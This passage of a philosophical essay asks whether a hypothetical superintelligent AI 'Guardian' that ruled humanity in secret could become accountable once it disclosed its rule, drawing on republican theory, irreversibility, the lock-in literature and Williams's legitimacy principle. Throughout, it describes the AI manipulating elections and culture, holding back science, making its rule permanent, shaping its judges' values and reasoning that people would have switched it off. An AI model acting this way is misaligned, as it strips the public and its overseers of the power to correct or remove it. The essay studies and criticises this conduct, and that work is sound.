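Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the argument to superintelligence. He starts with a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Much writing on the dangers of AI asks how to ensure that a superintelligent AI would be friendly. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Following Pettit, he holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", and he stresses both parts of the phrase. A government must listen to reason and justify itself in terms that citizens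 accept. It must also be a hostage, meaning that something checks its power if citizens are not convinced. Ultimately that check is their ability to overthrow it.

The Guardian could do very well on the first half. It might listen for years, answer every objection and change its mind about some of them. The second half concerns what happens when people still say no after hearing its best explanation. If the Guardian keeps ruling anyway, it is still their master, even if it regrets their refusal and stays polite.

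Some power over other people is harmless on this view. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, imagines that you spend too much on impulsive weekends abroad, so you give him your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. If he refuses to hand it over on a Friday evening, he interferes with you but does not dominate you, because you set the terms. Nobody gave the Guardian its power on such terms, although it might also claim to save people from impulses they would regret. It took that power in secret and let people think the limits on their choices were their own doing.

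Pettit's test for whether a state dominates its citizens when it decides against them is whether they can regard the decision as tough luck, much as they would a natural accident, and have no reason to resent it. Under covert rule, people did regard the Guardian's decisions as bad luck, because it had disguised them that way, and they stop doing so when they learn the truth.

### The Guardian that promises to step down

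Suppose that on the day of disclosure the Guardian promises to step down if people vote it out, and that it would keep its promise. Do people now have the power to reject it?

There is a good case that voters do have the power to remove the Guardian if it is disposed to leave when they vote it out. An elected president also leaves office because of how people are disposed to behave. She is willing to go, the guards are willing to take orders from her successor, and officials are willing to recognise the result. A constitution has no effect unless people are willing to follow it. If the power of voters always depends on dispositions like these, it seems arbitrary to exclude the Guardian's, which may be far more reliable than those of any human politician.

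A rival account of freedom supports this. According to Goldwater, the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer treat interference as a matter of probability, while Pettit ties freedom to having the status of a free person. On Carter and Kramer's view, a Guardian that is almost certain to obey might leave people freer than a republic with a small chance of a coup.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny may also think that good dispositions can be enough. He objects to subordination, which means being set beneath another person in a hierarchy, and Pettit quotes him as saying that equal influence over decisions can rest on the disposition of powerful people to respect it. Kolodny's theory concerns relations among human beings, so it would need some extension to cover an AI. Pettit objects that this view asks too little of the powerful. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has power over his wife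 Nora under the law and culture of the time. If subordination were the only problem, Pettit says, it would be enough for Torvald to be full of goodwill and perhaps to regret his power, but for a republican, Nora needs a change in the law.

In reply to the argument from probability, Pettit says people have two separate reasons to worry about someone with power over them. One is the chance that the person will use it, which shrinks as the person becomes more reliable. The other is being under that person's power at all, however reliable the person is. Pettit also distinguishes an agent who already has such power from the possibility that one might appear. Officers who might one day plot together endanger a republic but don't yet dominate anyone, whereas the Guardian already does.

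The comparison with a president also leaves out her dependence on other people. If she refuses to leave office, she needs the help of thousands of people, any of whom may decline. Her removal depends on what people across society, including many voters, are disposed to do, whereas the Guardian's promise depends on the Guardian itself. Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, says that people control a state only if their influence is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". Influence that works only while the ruler cooperates does not meet the second of these requirements.

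Rost's closest historical example of a ruler who gave up power is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the office, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned immediately. According to Rost, the institution worked because the dictator had only a limited advantage in ability over other Romans, his community expected him to leave and could enforce this, and staying would have damaged his reputation and had political consequences. Without those constraints, the Romans would have been relying on his character.

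Numbers alone would not give the public a power of its own either. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that since a despot's subjects keep him in place by paying taxes and obeying, they could bring him down by stopping. Pettit thinks this is a fallacy, because people will stop only if each expects the others to stop too, and they can expect that only if they share a plan. An election is a ready-made plan for removing a ruler. Nobody could have made a plan to remove the Guardian while it ruled in secret, and when it confesses, the only plan available may be the one it has just proposed.

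Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this approach defeats itself. If the people are strong enough to resist their government, they are strong enough to dominate any individual, so there is always a master. Pettit answers that the people are more like a team with a few set plans than like an agent that can plan for anything. Drivers who follow the rules of the road act together to avoid collisions, but they have no plan for acting against cyclists. This may not be much comfort to an unpopular minority, since a crowd can make a new plan quickly. But even if Simpson is right, he shows that republican freedom is harder to achieve than Pettit believes, which does little to help the case for the Guardian, since it can make whatever plans it likes.

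So the promise gives people a permission, which may be very valuable. Those who vote against the Guardian will get what they voted for, so a defender who cares only about what actually happens will see nothing missing.

### A Guardian that cannot want to disobey

The defender can suppose that the Guardian's design guarantees that it will step down when people vote it out, and that no argument, threat or change of mind could make it want to do otherwise. The republican can then no longer say that people depend on a will that might turn against them.

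Sparrow considers a similar AI that is guaranteed never to want to act against humanity's wishes, and admits that it pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He first answers that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. But he then says that freedom would require an AI that could not act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. These two AIs seem barely different. If the first is guaranteed never to have the desire and the second can't have it, the same things will happen under both, and nobody could tell them apart by watching.

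Pettit's definition of domination can be read in two ways, so it doesn't settle whether the Guardian dominates people. On the first reading, it does as long as it has the means to interfere, because it could interfere if it wanted to. The second reading considers only what the Guardian can do as it is actually built, and on that reading perhaps it doesn't dominate anyone. Pettit gives the defender some support for the second reading when he says that someone who has the material resources to interfere but doesn't know it lacks the power to interfere. This implies that a fact about an agent's mind can take away its power. The defender can argue that a permanent inability to want something does so just as ignorance does. A republican might answer that ignorance can end at any moment and that Pettit counts the person as powerful from then on, but this helps the defender, since the Guardian's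 inability never ends.

The defender seems to be right about the pure case. Passengers do not need a lift's permission to go up. If the Guardian's obedience is equally mechanical, the vote works like a button, and the public has the power to reject the Guardian. Premise 1 would then be satisfied and premise 2 would be false. Sparrow suspects that something so constrained might not count as an agent, but that would matter little to a public that wanted to remove it.

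The pure case is difficult to reach, however. If the Guardian can rewrite its own motives, people again have only its promise to obey. It must also interpret the instruction to leave when people vote it out, which includes deciding who may vote, whether the count was fair, and whether a vote taken during a panic expresses what people really want. Even a Guardian that was incapable of disobeying the public could therefore have the final say on what the public had told it to do. Sparrow adds that fixing an AI's motives would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of our interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Rost says that no one has demonstrated a design that would make it impossible for an AI this capable to get round its constraints, but does not rule out that an AI might come to accept them through its own reasoning. The AI would then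 have good reasons to keep its promise, but people would still have no guarantee that it would.

### Six tests and one shared weakness

Rost's example is much more favourable to the AI than covert rule. The AI has a public role, a constitution confines it to a defined task such as monitoring threats to human survival, and human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must periodically reauthorise it. Even this AI has trouble with all six tests that Rost applies.

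| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can its authority be justified in terms citizens can follow? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can a forum see what it does, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failure that technical progress might cure |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might cure |
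| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better design might cure |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might cure |

Accountability is not among the four structural failures, which are those that persist however people build the AI. Rost thinks better methods of reading an AI's reasoning might make it possible to design ways of holding the AI to account. Critics of late disclosure should therefore be cautious about claiming that nobody could ever hold a superintelligent ruler to account. But Rost adds that calling the failure of accountability technical may understate it, because the parts of accountability depend on one another.

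Central banks show that when one of these parts is weak, the others normally still work. Legislators know less than the bankers, but they have staff economists and can see whether inflation is on target. If a bank's published minutes are evasive, legislators can press its governor at a hearing, and if the hearing goes badly, politicians can appoint someone else next time.

Rost argues that when an AI far outthinks its overseers, the checks weaken together because they all rely on the overseers' ability to judge its work for themselves. Overseers who can't assess its reasoning or record can't tell a good answer from a merely persuasive one at the hearing, or know whether the AI deserves a penalty. The same weakness undermines legitimacy, which requires citizens to understand the AI's reasons, and non-domination, which requires them to contest its decisions.

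Rost takes the tests from democratic theory and applies them to something no democracy has ever contained, which might seem to rig the result. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks largely passing on accountability, for example, and the use of secret algorithms in criminal sentencing partly failing on legitimacy. The tests can therefore tell one institution from another, but this won't persuade someone who thinks a ruler should answer only for its results. Rost points out that even this person needs an independent way to measure those results.

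The shared weakness matters less for rejection than for the other powers. A patient can dismiss a doctor whose reasoning she can't follow, even if doing so is a terrible mistake. Similarly, people who understood almost nothing about the Guardian could remove it if they had a means that worked. The threat to that power is the Guardian's ability to get round whatever means they use. Rost agrees with the republicans here that a formal right to override an AI is not enough if people can't exercise it in practice.

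## Irreversible decisions and locked-in institutions

A town that regrets building a bypass can pay to dig it up, but it can't get back the summer spent building it. Whether the decision was reversible depends on what counts as undoing it. The same difficulty arises with Premise 2, which is that after lock-in or dependence, people can no longer punish the Guardian, reverse what it did or remove it.

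The Guardian's defender could argue that, strictly speaking, every act is irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and loses that afternoon for good. If every act is irreversible, the complaint that the Guardian acted irreversibly applies to every government and everyone else.

But *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and asks whether each only describes something or also evaluates it. A cup of coffee cools irreversibly in the physicist's sense, which doesn't imply that the cooling is bad. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible means that no treatment will restore feeling, and an economist who calls an investment irreversible means that the investor can't get the money back. The objection relies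 on something like the physicist's sense, while people who complain about the Guardian mean something closer to the doctor's.

Sunstein adds that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. If a government builds a highway in May, nobody can use that land for anything else in May, but a later government can still remove the highway. Environmentalists who worry about irreversible harm mean large, lasting changes for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but hardly matters. Sunstein also doubts that a clear line separates the reversible from the irreversible, since the practical question is usually how much it would cost to put things back.

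If the Guardian secretly tipped an election in 2050, nobody can rerun it. But if people can hold an honest election in 2054, they have lost control of their government for four years, not permanently. So the defender is right that nobody can undo the past, and critics of late disclosure shouldn't rest their case on that. They need to show that people can't end the arrangement that lets the Guardian keep making such decisions.

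### Irreversible for whom?

A new law may be irreversible for a citizen who has to live under it but not for the government that passed it. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, therefore define irreversibility relative to a given party. A change is irreversible for a party if its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer, if the party can't undo them and can't acquire the means to, and if the change destroys something the party has reason to regard as irreplaceable or creates something without an equivalent, such as nuclear waste. Their main case is Tanzania, whose government leased land to foreign investors for 99 years, so the farmers who used the land will die before the country gets it back.

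A Guardian that promised to hand over power in 99 years would be in the same position as the Tanzanian government. Humanity could wait that long, but hardly anyone who heard the promise would live to see it kept.

This definition counts a loss as irreversible only if the lost thing is irreplaceable, so whether the loss of self-government qualifies depends on why people value it. If they value it only because it tends to produce good policy, then a Guardian that produces better policy has replaced it, and they have suffered no irreversible loss. If they value it for its own sake, nothing the Guardian provides can replace it. Pols and Romijn make the answer depend on what the affected party has reason to value, which seems right, but it means that the defender and the critic will disagree about whether anything irreversible has happened.

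When a Guardian has ruled in secret, it matters who can undo its decisions. It might have persuaded a country to abolish its regional parliaments, cooled the planet with engineered particles that no human scientist understands, and let patients die by withholding a cure in order to stay hidden. Once people learned of this, they could restore the parliaments themselves, but they could remove the particles only with the Guardian's help, and nobody could bring back the patients.

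Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible if all of humanity together couldn't reverse it. By that definition, the particles in the sky are as irreversible as the patients' deaths, even though the Guardian could clear the sky within a year. The definition wasn't designed for a ruler outside humanity, but it gives the right result for accountability. If people must ask the Guardian to clear the sky, they depend on its permission and have no power to reverse the decision themselves.

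The boundary can move, because people might learn to remove the particles in thirty years. But a Guardian that has held back human science to protect its lead has also lengthened the list of things people can't undo without it. Pols and Romijn warn of a related effect, in which an irreversible harm leaves a community less able to recover from the next one.

Even the parliaments are a harder case than they look. Sunstein (2018) notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that some losses are irreparable because nobody can restore what was lost, and that in other cases outsiders may never know whether a repair was enough. The country can elect new members and reopen the buildings, but after decades of covert rule its citizens would have trouble telling whether the new parliaments were making their own decisions.

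### What a power to refuse is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when it makes sense to cut down a forest of ancient redwoods. Claude Henry independently published a similar analysis that year. As Sunstein retells the case, the authorities don't yet know how much people will value the forest or the timber. If they preserve the trees, they can still cut them after learning that the timber is worth more, but if they cut the trees and learn that the forest was worth more, they can't get it back. So it is worth giving something up to keep the forest while they find out. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by such a delay "quasi-option value". It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

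The same reasoning gives a rough measure of what people lose when they can't refuse the Guardian. In this example, which uses invented figures, the Guardian's rule has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to humanity and a 0.2 probability of being worth −30, perhaps because the Guardian has misunderstood something important about human welfare. The disclosure reveals which is true. For simplicity, all of this value comes after the disclosure, so people who reject the Guardian at once avoid the whole −30 and lose only 2 from the upheaval.

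If they can reject the Guardian, they will keep a good one and remove a bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6. If they can't, they must keep whichever Guardian they have, and the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2. The power to reject it is therefore worth 5.6.

If people can reject the Guardian but don't know which kind it is, they keep it, because keeping it is worth 2 on average and rejecting it is worth −2.

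| Expected value | People can't reject | People can reject at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| They don't know which Guardian they have | 2 | 2 |
| They know | 2 | 7.6 |

To improve the outcome, people need both knowledge of the AI's rule and the power to undo it. If the AI rules in secret and confesses only when its rule can't be undone, they never have both at once, so they get 2 both before and after the confession. After the confession only one course is open to them, so the information can't help them choose.

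Even if people keep the power to refuse, delaying disclosure makes that power less valuable. If half of the good or harm had already happened by the day of disclosure, rejecting a bad Guardian would save people only 13 (the 15 still to come, minus the 2 lost by rejecting it), and the power to refuse would be worth 2.6 instead of 5.6.

The defender can fairly object that the table assumes people use the power to refuse well. They might panic and throw out a good Guardian, turning +10 into −2. With these figures, if people always removed a bad Guardian, they would have to reject a good one about 58% of the time before the power did more harm than good. But that threshold depends heavily on how likely the Guardian is to be good. If the probability is 0.99, the power is worth only 0.28, and people would be better off without it if they rejected a good Guardian more than about 2% of the time.

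Someone who is nearly certain that the Guardian is good, and thinks the public foolish, can use the same arithmetic to argue against letting people refuse. The disagreement is then about where the 0.99 came from. Only the Guardian could have estimated it before the disclosure, and a Guardian with a mistaken idea of human welfare might be just as confident. The disclosure may not settle the matter either. If a bad Guardian would publish the same flattering record as a good one, its readers are still in the top row of the table.

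Some people will reject a calculation that puts self-government and welfare on one scale. Sunstein describes a second view of irreversible loss, in which the extinction of the tiger is bad because tigers are unique and no sum of money is equivalent to them. Someone who sees self-government this way will say that the table leaves out most of what people lost. Sunstein grants that this view doesn't dictate any particular policy. *Irreversible Loss* (2022) also gives reasons for avoiding such losses that go beyond keeping one's own options open, including the care people have for things that will outlive them and possible duties to future generations, who would inherit the Guardian without having heard its confession first-hand.

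The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. According to Sunstein, the courts have insisted that agencies prepare these statements before they make the commitments. An agency that published a study of a forest after felling it would not have complied, however good the study was. Disclosing an AI's secret rule after it can no longer be undone has the same defect, even if the disclosure is thorough.

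### How an AI could make its rule last

Every government meant to last forever has either fallen or is too recent to judge. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines why regimes have been so unstable and concludes that AI could remove most of the causes. It argues that it will be feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but doesn't claim that anyone will build them. The argument requires only artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and doesn't assume superintelligence.

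To last, an institution has to preserve its goals. People used to do this by writing them down, but nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought about a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind and consult it. Computers can copy that mind exactly, and if accidents damage the copies independently, the chance that most of them go wrong falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. With copies spread around the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. A Guardian is already such a mind, so it would not have to build one.

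The institution also has to carry out its goals competently. Human institutions struggle with this because their staff also want other things, such as status and an easy life. An AI institution could test its workers in thousands of simulated crises, regularly return them to an earlier state, and have less experienced copies check the more experienced ones. In a difficult case, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it for a ruling. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

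Some of these methods would weaken any later attempt to hold the AI to account. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution afraid of changing its values could refuse to consider arguments that might change them, and could even halt philosophy. A Guardian that protected its values this way might answer the public's questions for years, having ensured that it would never consider the objections most likely to persuade it.

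Finally, the institution has to prevent disruption. Many rebellions succeed because soldiers and officials join them or stand aside, but an institution run by loyal AIs doesn't need human soldiers or officials. La Boétie advised the subjects of a despot to stop obeying, but this would fail even if everybody did it at once, because the ruler could do without their work. People could threaten the institution only by attacking it. Finnveden and colleagues think it could prevent this with enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space to start again. Natural disasters would threaten AIs less than humans, because an asteroid or a giant volcano endangers civilisation mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, which AIs don't need.

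All of this describes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's powers agree to set it up, but a hidden Guardian can't ask them to. It could nudge voters and inventors for decades and still have no factories, robots or army. When it confessed, people might switch off the computers it ran on. Asimov's Machines avoided this problem because people had openly put them in charge of the economy, and only the extent of their control was secret. A Guardian would have to do something similar, for example by getting people to hand their power stations and armies to AI systems that they believed were independent of one another. Premise 2 is much more plausible for a Guardian like that than for one that relies on nudges.

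A lasting institution can still be open to change by the public. Finnveden and colleagues point out that rulers could make revolution impossible and still let the population change things by voting. They think it might be good to build institutions that resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. Such an arrangement could last a million years without being institutional lock-in if the people living under it really could change it.

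### A ruler that could let go but won't

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that this definition requires saying for whom change is impossible, which is difficult if the world contains beings designed to dislike certain changes. MacAskill similarly notes that in some of the cases that concern him most, the people in power could change course at any time but never will. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he therefore defines lock-in by probability. A feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out shrinks a great deal.

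That definition works for forecasting but less well for a question about accountability, because it doesn't distinguish people who have thought hard and settled on their constitution from people who are stuck with one. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a version of this drawback. Whether a ruler answers to the public depends on what the public can do, so it helps here to specify who can or can't make the change. For example, if a Guardian could resign but certainly won't, its rule is locked in for everyone else.

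It may be hard to say when the public lost its power to refuse. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a world government that can keep itself in power for ten years uses that time to secure another twenty, then uses those to secure forty more. No single step makes its rule permanent, and the point of no return may come long before the technology for permanent rule exists. A Guardian could follow this path without ever deciding to rule forever. If asked when it took that power away, it might honestly reply that it had only ever extended its protection for a limited time.

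Human governments have also kept temporary emergency powers for decades. The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that emergency measures tend to outlast the emergencies that prompted them. Northern Ireland's parliament passed its Special Powers Act in 1922 for one year, kept renewing it, and made it permanent in 1933. After the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, then renewed and re-enacted its powers until Parliament passed a permanent Terrorism Act in 2000.

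These are striking cases rather than a representative sample, and some emergency measures do end. Britain scrapped its wartime identity cards in 1952, after the motorist Clarence Willcock refused to show his to a policeman and the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for routinely demanding them. But that took a government that had to face the voters, a judge who could hear Willcock's case, and a citizen who knew about the cards, since people can't refuse to comply with an emergency measure they don't know exists.

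### Would lock-in hold?

There are good reasons to doubt that anything lasts a trillion years. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could preserve information and put down opposition, but less confident that its AIs would keep the same goals. An AI has to keep learning, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, new knowledge might shift them. The concepts it uses to state its goals might also change in meaning. On security, they are most uncertain about hacking, since a minor flaw in a divided world might be disastrous in a centralised one. The institution might also eventually meet aliens with stronger militaries, though probably not for billions of years.

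MacAskill responds to a more general doubt, that the effects of anything people do now will eventually "wash out", as they usually have in the past. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. The comparison illustrates how history could settle but gives little reason to believe that it will, because someone who expects history to stay turbulent will reject the comparison. His better argument is that much past change came from death, invention and conquest, and that advanced technology could end all three. He doesn't claim to be confident that this will happen.

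Most of these doubts about whether a lock-in would last make little difference to the people the Guardian rules. A lock-in that fails after ten thousand years has still outlasted everyone who heard the confession. Its failure also might not give people any power. If the Guardian's goals drift, people will have a different ruler that they also didn't choose and that may be less kind. If aliens defeat it, the aliens will rule. Of the possible failures that Finnveden and colleagues raise, hacking is the most likely to give people some power, but having to break into their ruler's computers to be heard would be a form of rebellion and wouldn't make the ruler accountable to them.

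So premise 2 requires the Guardian to be secure for about a lifetime after it confesses, which is a far more modest claim than eternal lock-in. But it also requires the Guardian to have gained physical control and not just influence, which covert rule doesn't guarantee.

### If the alternative was extinction

The Guardian may reply that people who complain about their lost options are lucky to be alive. In the third year of its rule, for example, it might have discovered that a laboratory was about to accidentally release a virus that would have killed everyone. It might then have altered an order for a chemical so that the experiment failed and the scientists moved on to something else. If it had done nothing, no later public would have existed to judge it. Extinction is also a kind of lock-in, and Finnveden and colleagues use it as an example.

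This is a strong defence, and the literature on irreversibility supports it. Pols and Romijn imagine that the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and only killing the tigers can save them. Something irreversible will happen either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer one course over the other. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy, where burning less coal may mean building more nuclear power stations, which also carry irreversible risks. "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility," he writes. Option value even favours the Guardian, because people who survive can still change course.

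This seems right as a defence of altering the order. But the example of the tigers and antelopes allows only two choices, and the Guardian had more than two once the experiment had failed. It could have told people what it had done and let them decide what to do about AIs that tamper with laboratories, stopped interfering, or gone on ruling in secret for sixty years. The rescue took about a week, and the virus can't justify the rest of the sixty years, because rescuing people doesn't give the rescuer a right to rule them.

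The defender's best answer is that the virus was not the only danger. At a 1% chance of such a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one in sixty years is about 45%. Finnveden and colleagues accept that there are outcomes many groups would agree must not happen even once, and that preventing them may take lasting institutions. Saving humanity would then require protection that continues after the first danger has passed.

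The risk of extinction justifies a permanent guard, which needs much less power than a ruler. To stop people from building doomsday weapons, the Guardian has to watch laboratories. It doesn't have to tip referendums, choose which inventions people dream of, or remove its critics from their jobs, as Asimov's Machines did. The Guardian may argue that everything is connected, and that a badly chosen finance minister today will lead to a war in twenty years. It may be right, but that reasoning would let it take over any decision, however small, and it would then be relying on the ordinary argument that the wise should rule.

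A standing guard doesn't obviously have to be secret either. Some of what it knows must be secret, such as the recipe for the virus, but the Guardian could withhold the recipe and still announce that it exists and watches laboratories. It needs a further reason for hiding itself, and the most likely is that people would have switched it off and then died in the next catastrophe. Switching it off might have been a terrible mistake, but the Guardian now invites people to judge that same decision after making sure that they can't make it.

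MacAskill shows how easily any ruler can reach this position. Whatever people value, they can protect it better by staying in power. A liberal may think it reckless to leave open the possibility that fascists will one day take over, and a fascist can reason the same way about liberals. Bad rulers can also use the argument from necessity, which doesn't make it false but does mean that somebody other than the ruler has to check it.

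A catastrophe that never happened leaves no damage to examine, but some evidence might survive in the case of the virus, such as samples in a freezer, the scientists' notebooks, and the scientists themselves if they were still alive. Independent virologists could examine the samples and say whether the danger was real, and if they confirmed it, people should believe the Guardian about that. The Guardian's claim that it had no gentler way to prevent the accident is harder to check. It might have been able to send the laboratory an anonymous warning, and only the Guardian knows whether it considered this and why it didn't try.

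The claim that openness would have been fatal is the hardest to check, because it is about how billions of people would have reacted to news they never received. Even a tamper-proof record would show only what the Guardian predicted at the time, and the Guardian never tested that prediction while it stayed hidden. In its first year, it could have told a dozen people about its rule, including some who were likely to object, and seen what they did.

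## Value lock-in: approval by people whose values the ruler has shaped

Suppose that when the Guardian discloses its rule, it gives people a working off-switch. Any majority can use it, the Guardian can't block it, and life without the Guardian would be bearable. But for a hundred years the Guardian has influenced which novels found publishers, which teachers got promoted and which ideas seemed embarrassing. Hardly anyone can imagine wanting to press the switch, and 97% vote to leave it alone.

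These people are not in institutional lock-in, since they could change their government today. They may be in value lock-in, where something has fixed the values that guide a society so that those values no longer change. Premise 1 requires only that the public be able to sanction, reverse or reject, and this public seems able to reject.

Appealing to people's power to remove the Guardian could undermine its defender's best argument. This was that a Guardian promising to step down has no power to disobey if its design makes it unable to want to. By the same reasoning, people who could never want to remove the Guardian have no power to remove it. The defender could say instead that power depends only on what would happen if people voted no. But then a Guardian that would get its way if it ever wanted to disobey also has power, even if its design prevents it from wanting to.

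Even if the public has the power to hold the AI to account, its verdict is flawed because the AI shaped the values of the people judging it. If a defendant had raised all twelve jurors, few people would trust an acquittal just because the jury was free to convict.

### Williams's critical theory principle

Bernard Williams argued that a state that rules by terror hasn't solved the problem that politics exists to solve, because its subjects are no safer than before. He thought a legitimate state has to offer each subject a justification of its power that they can accept. Because a state might manufacture that acceptance, he added the critical theory principle: acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power that needs justifying produced it. A lack of complaints doesn't count for much either, because people can be, in his words, "drilled by coercive power into accepting its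 exercise" (quoted in Hall 2015, *Bernard Williams and the Basic Legitimation Demand*).

*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) traces the principle to a worry about circularity. Williams imagined people whose instructors have taught them to believe that their social order is just. They trust the instructors because the order gives the instructors authority. When they look for an independent way to assess the instructors, they find none. This doesn't show that the order is unjust. But if someone learns that she accepts a moral claim *solely* because of another person's power, Williams says, she has no reason to go on accepting it.

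The word "sole" matters. A farmer approves of the Guardian because no army has come near his village in ninety years. The Guardian's power caused the peace, but people objected to having their villages burned long before the Guardian existed, so the farmer is judging the Guardian by a standard it didn't give him. His neighbour approves because she finds it obvious that wiser minds should rule, which she learned from schoolbooks the Guardian had secretly edited. The principle disqualifies her approval but not his. His approval covers less than hers, though, because being glad of the peace is not the same as having a view on whether anyone should have ruled him in secret.

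Some invented figures illustrate how shaping a public's values weakens its approval as evidence. Suppose again that a Guardian has a 0.8 probability of being good. An independent public would approve of a good Guardian with probability 0.9 and of a bad one with probability 0.2, so its approval should raise the 0.8 to about 0.95. A public brought up to approve would do so with probability 0.99 if the Guardian was good and 0.95 if it was bad, so its approval should raise the 0.8 only to about 0.81. Its disapproval, however, would lower the figure to about 0.44, because a bad Guardian is five times as likely as a good one to lose the support of people it has trained to approve. Shaping the public's values therefore removes most of the confidence a Guardian would gain from approval, but only a small part of what it would lose from disapproval.

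### Aytac's objection

Aytac thinks the critical theory principle fits badly with the rest of Williams's theory. As a political realist, Williams wanted to derive political standards from the nature of politics, not from a prior moral theory. He started from the difference between ruling people and merely dominating them. Aytac reads the principle as a test of how people form beliefs, and argues that people can form a belief in a circular way without anybody dominating them.

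In Aytac's example, a ruler discriminates against a minority. The majority come to feel that she is one of them, and out of loyalty they accept her justification for ruling. Because her power produced their acceptance, it doesn't count under the principle. But she used that power against the minority. Aytac compares the majority to a woman who feels safer, perhaps foolishly, after the police arrest a violent man. The arrest influenced her, but the police didn't coerce her. The ruler may also share her supporters' bias, in which case she isn't hiding a clearer view from them.

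He therefore proposes a narrower principle. Acceptance does not count if the power in question was its only cause *and* the ruler exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept. This still discounts acceptance produced by indoctrination in compulsory schools. It also discounts acceptance produced by censorship, because a state that silences newspapers gains a power to mislead their readers.

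Critics of late disclosure can accept this revision. A Guardian that curates culture is much more like the censor than the biased ruler, since it knows exactly what it has kept from people. The revision also helps with a case where the original principle seems too strict. Suppose the Guardian never interfered with any books but stopped every war, mostly by influencing a few generals. Three generations of peace made people placid, so they don't much mind having a ruler. Their approval is worthless under the original principle, but it probably counts under Aytac's version, because their placidity is a side effect of power used on other people. That seems fairer, since a ruler doesn't cheat by making life pleasant.

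Both versions concern *coercive* power, though, and Aytac traces the censor's power to mislead back to an act of force, such as shutting down a newspaper. This leaves a gap, because a Guardian that worked entirely by suggestion might never have forced anyone to do anything. Williams did allow for a broader sense of coercion that includes preventing people from hearing of other options, and in his remark about the sole reason for a belief he wrote only of "somebody's power", without saying it had to be coercive. The case against the Guardian needs one of these broader formulations.

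### Conditioners and sour grapes

C. S. Lewis described an extreme form of value-shaping in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He feared that a future generation of "conditioners", with an all-powerful state and an irresistible science of the mind, could make their descendants into whatever they pleased, even deciding what kind of conscience people had. Lewis compared traditional teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

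Lewis expected conditioners who had stepped outside all morality to have only their own impulses to guide them. That part of his argument doesn't apply to the Guardian, which by hypothesis cares about human good, but his comparison of conditioners with traditional teachers is still useful. A traditional teacher is subject to the standards he passes on, so a boy who has learned from him that lying is wrong can fault him for lying. A conditioner chooses the standards and can leave out any that would count against him. If the Guardian spent a century teaching people to prize honesty and self-government, it would give them the means to condemn it, and their approval would count for more. If people slowly came to care less about those values while it ruled, they should want to know why.

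People's preferences can also change without anyone shaping them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asked why we should judge a society's justice by how well it satisfies people's wants if they have already adjusted those wants to fit what they can get. He also warned against assuming that rulers caused their subjects' resignation just because they benefit from it.

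This problem arises even if the Guardian has left everyone's values alone. When people learn that they have a ruler they can't refuse, the least painful response is to decide that they wouldn't have wanted to refuse it. Elster suggested that freedom to do otherwise is a partial safeguard. If a woman could easily leave her village and stays, her wish to stay is unlikely to be resignation. People who learn of the Guardian too late to refuse its rule don't have that safeguard. One sign of sour grapes would be approval that climbed steadily in the years after the confession although nobody had learned anything new about the Guardian's record.
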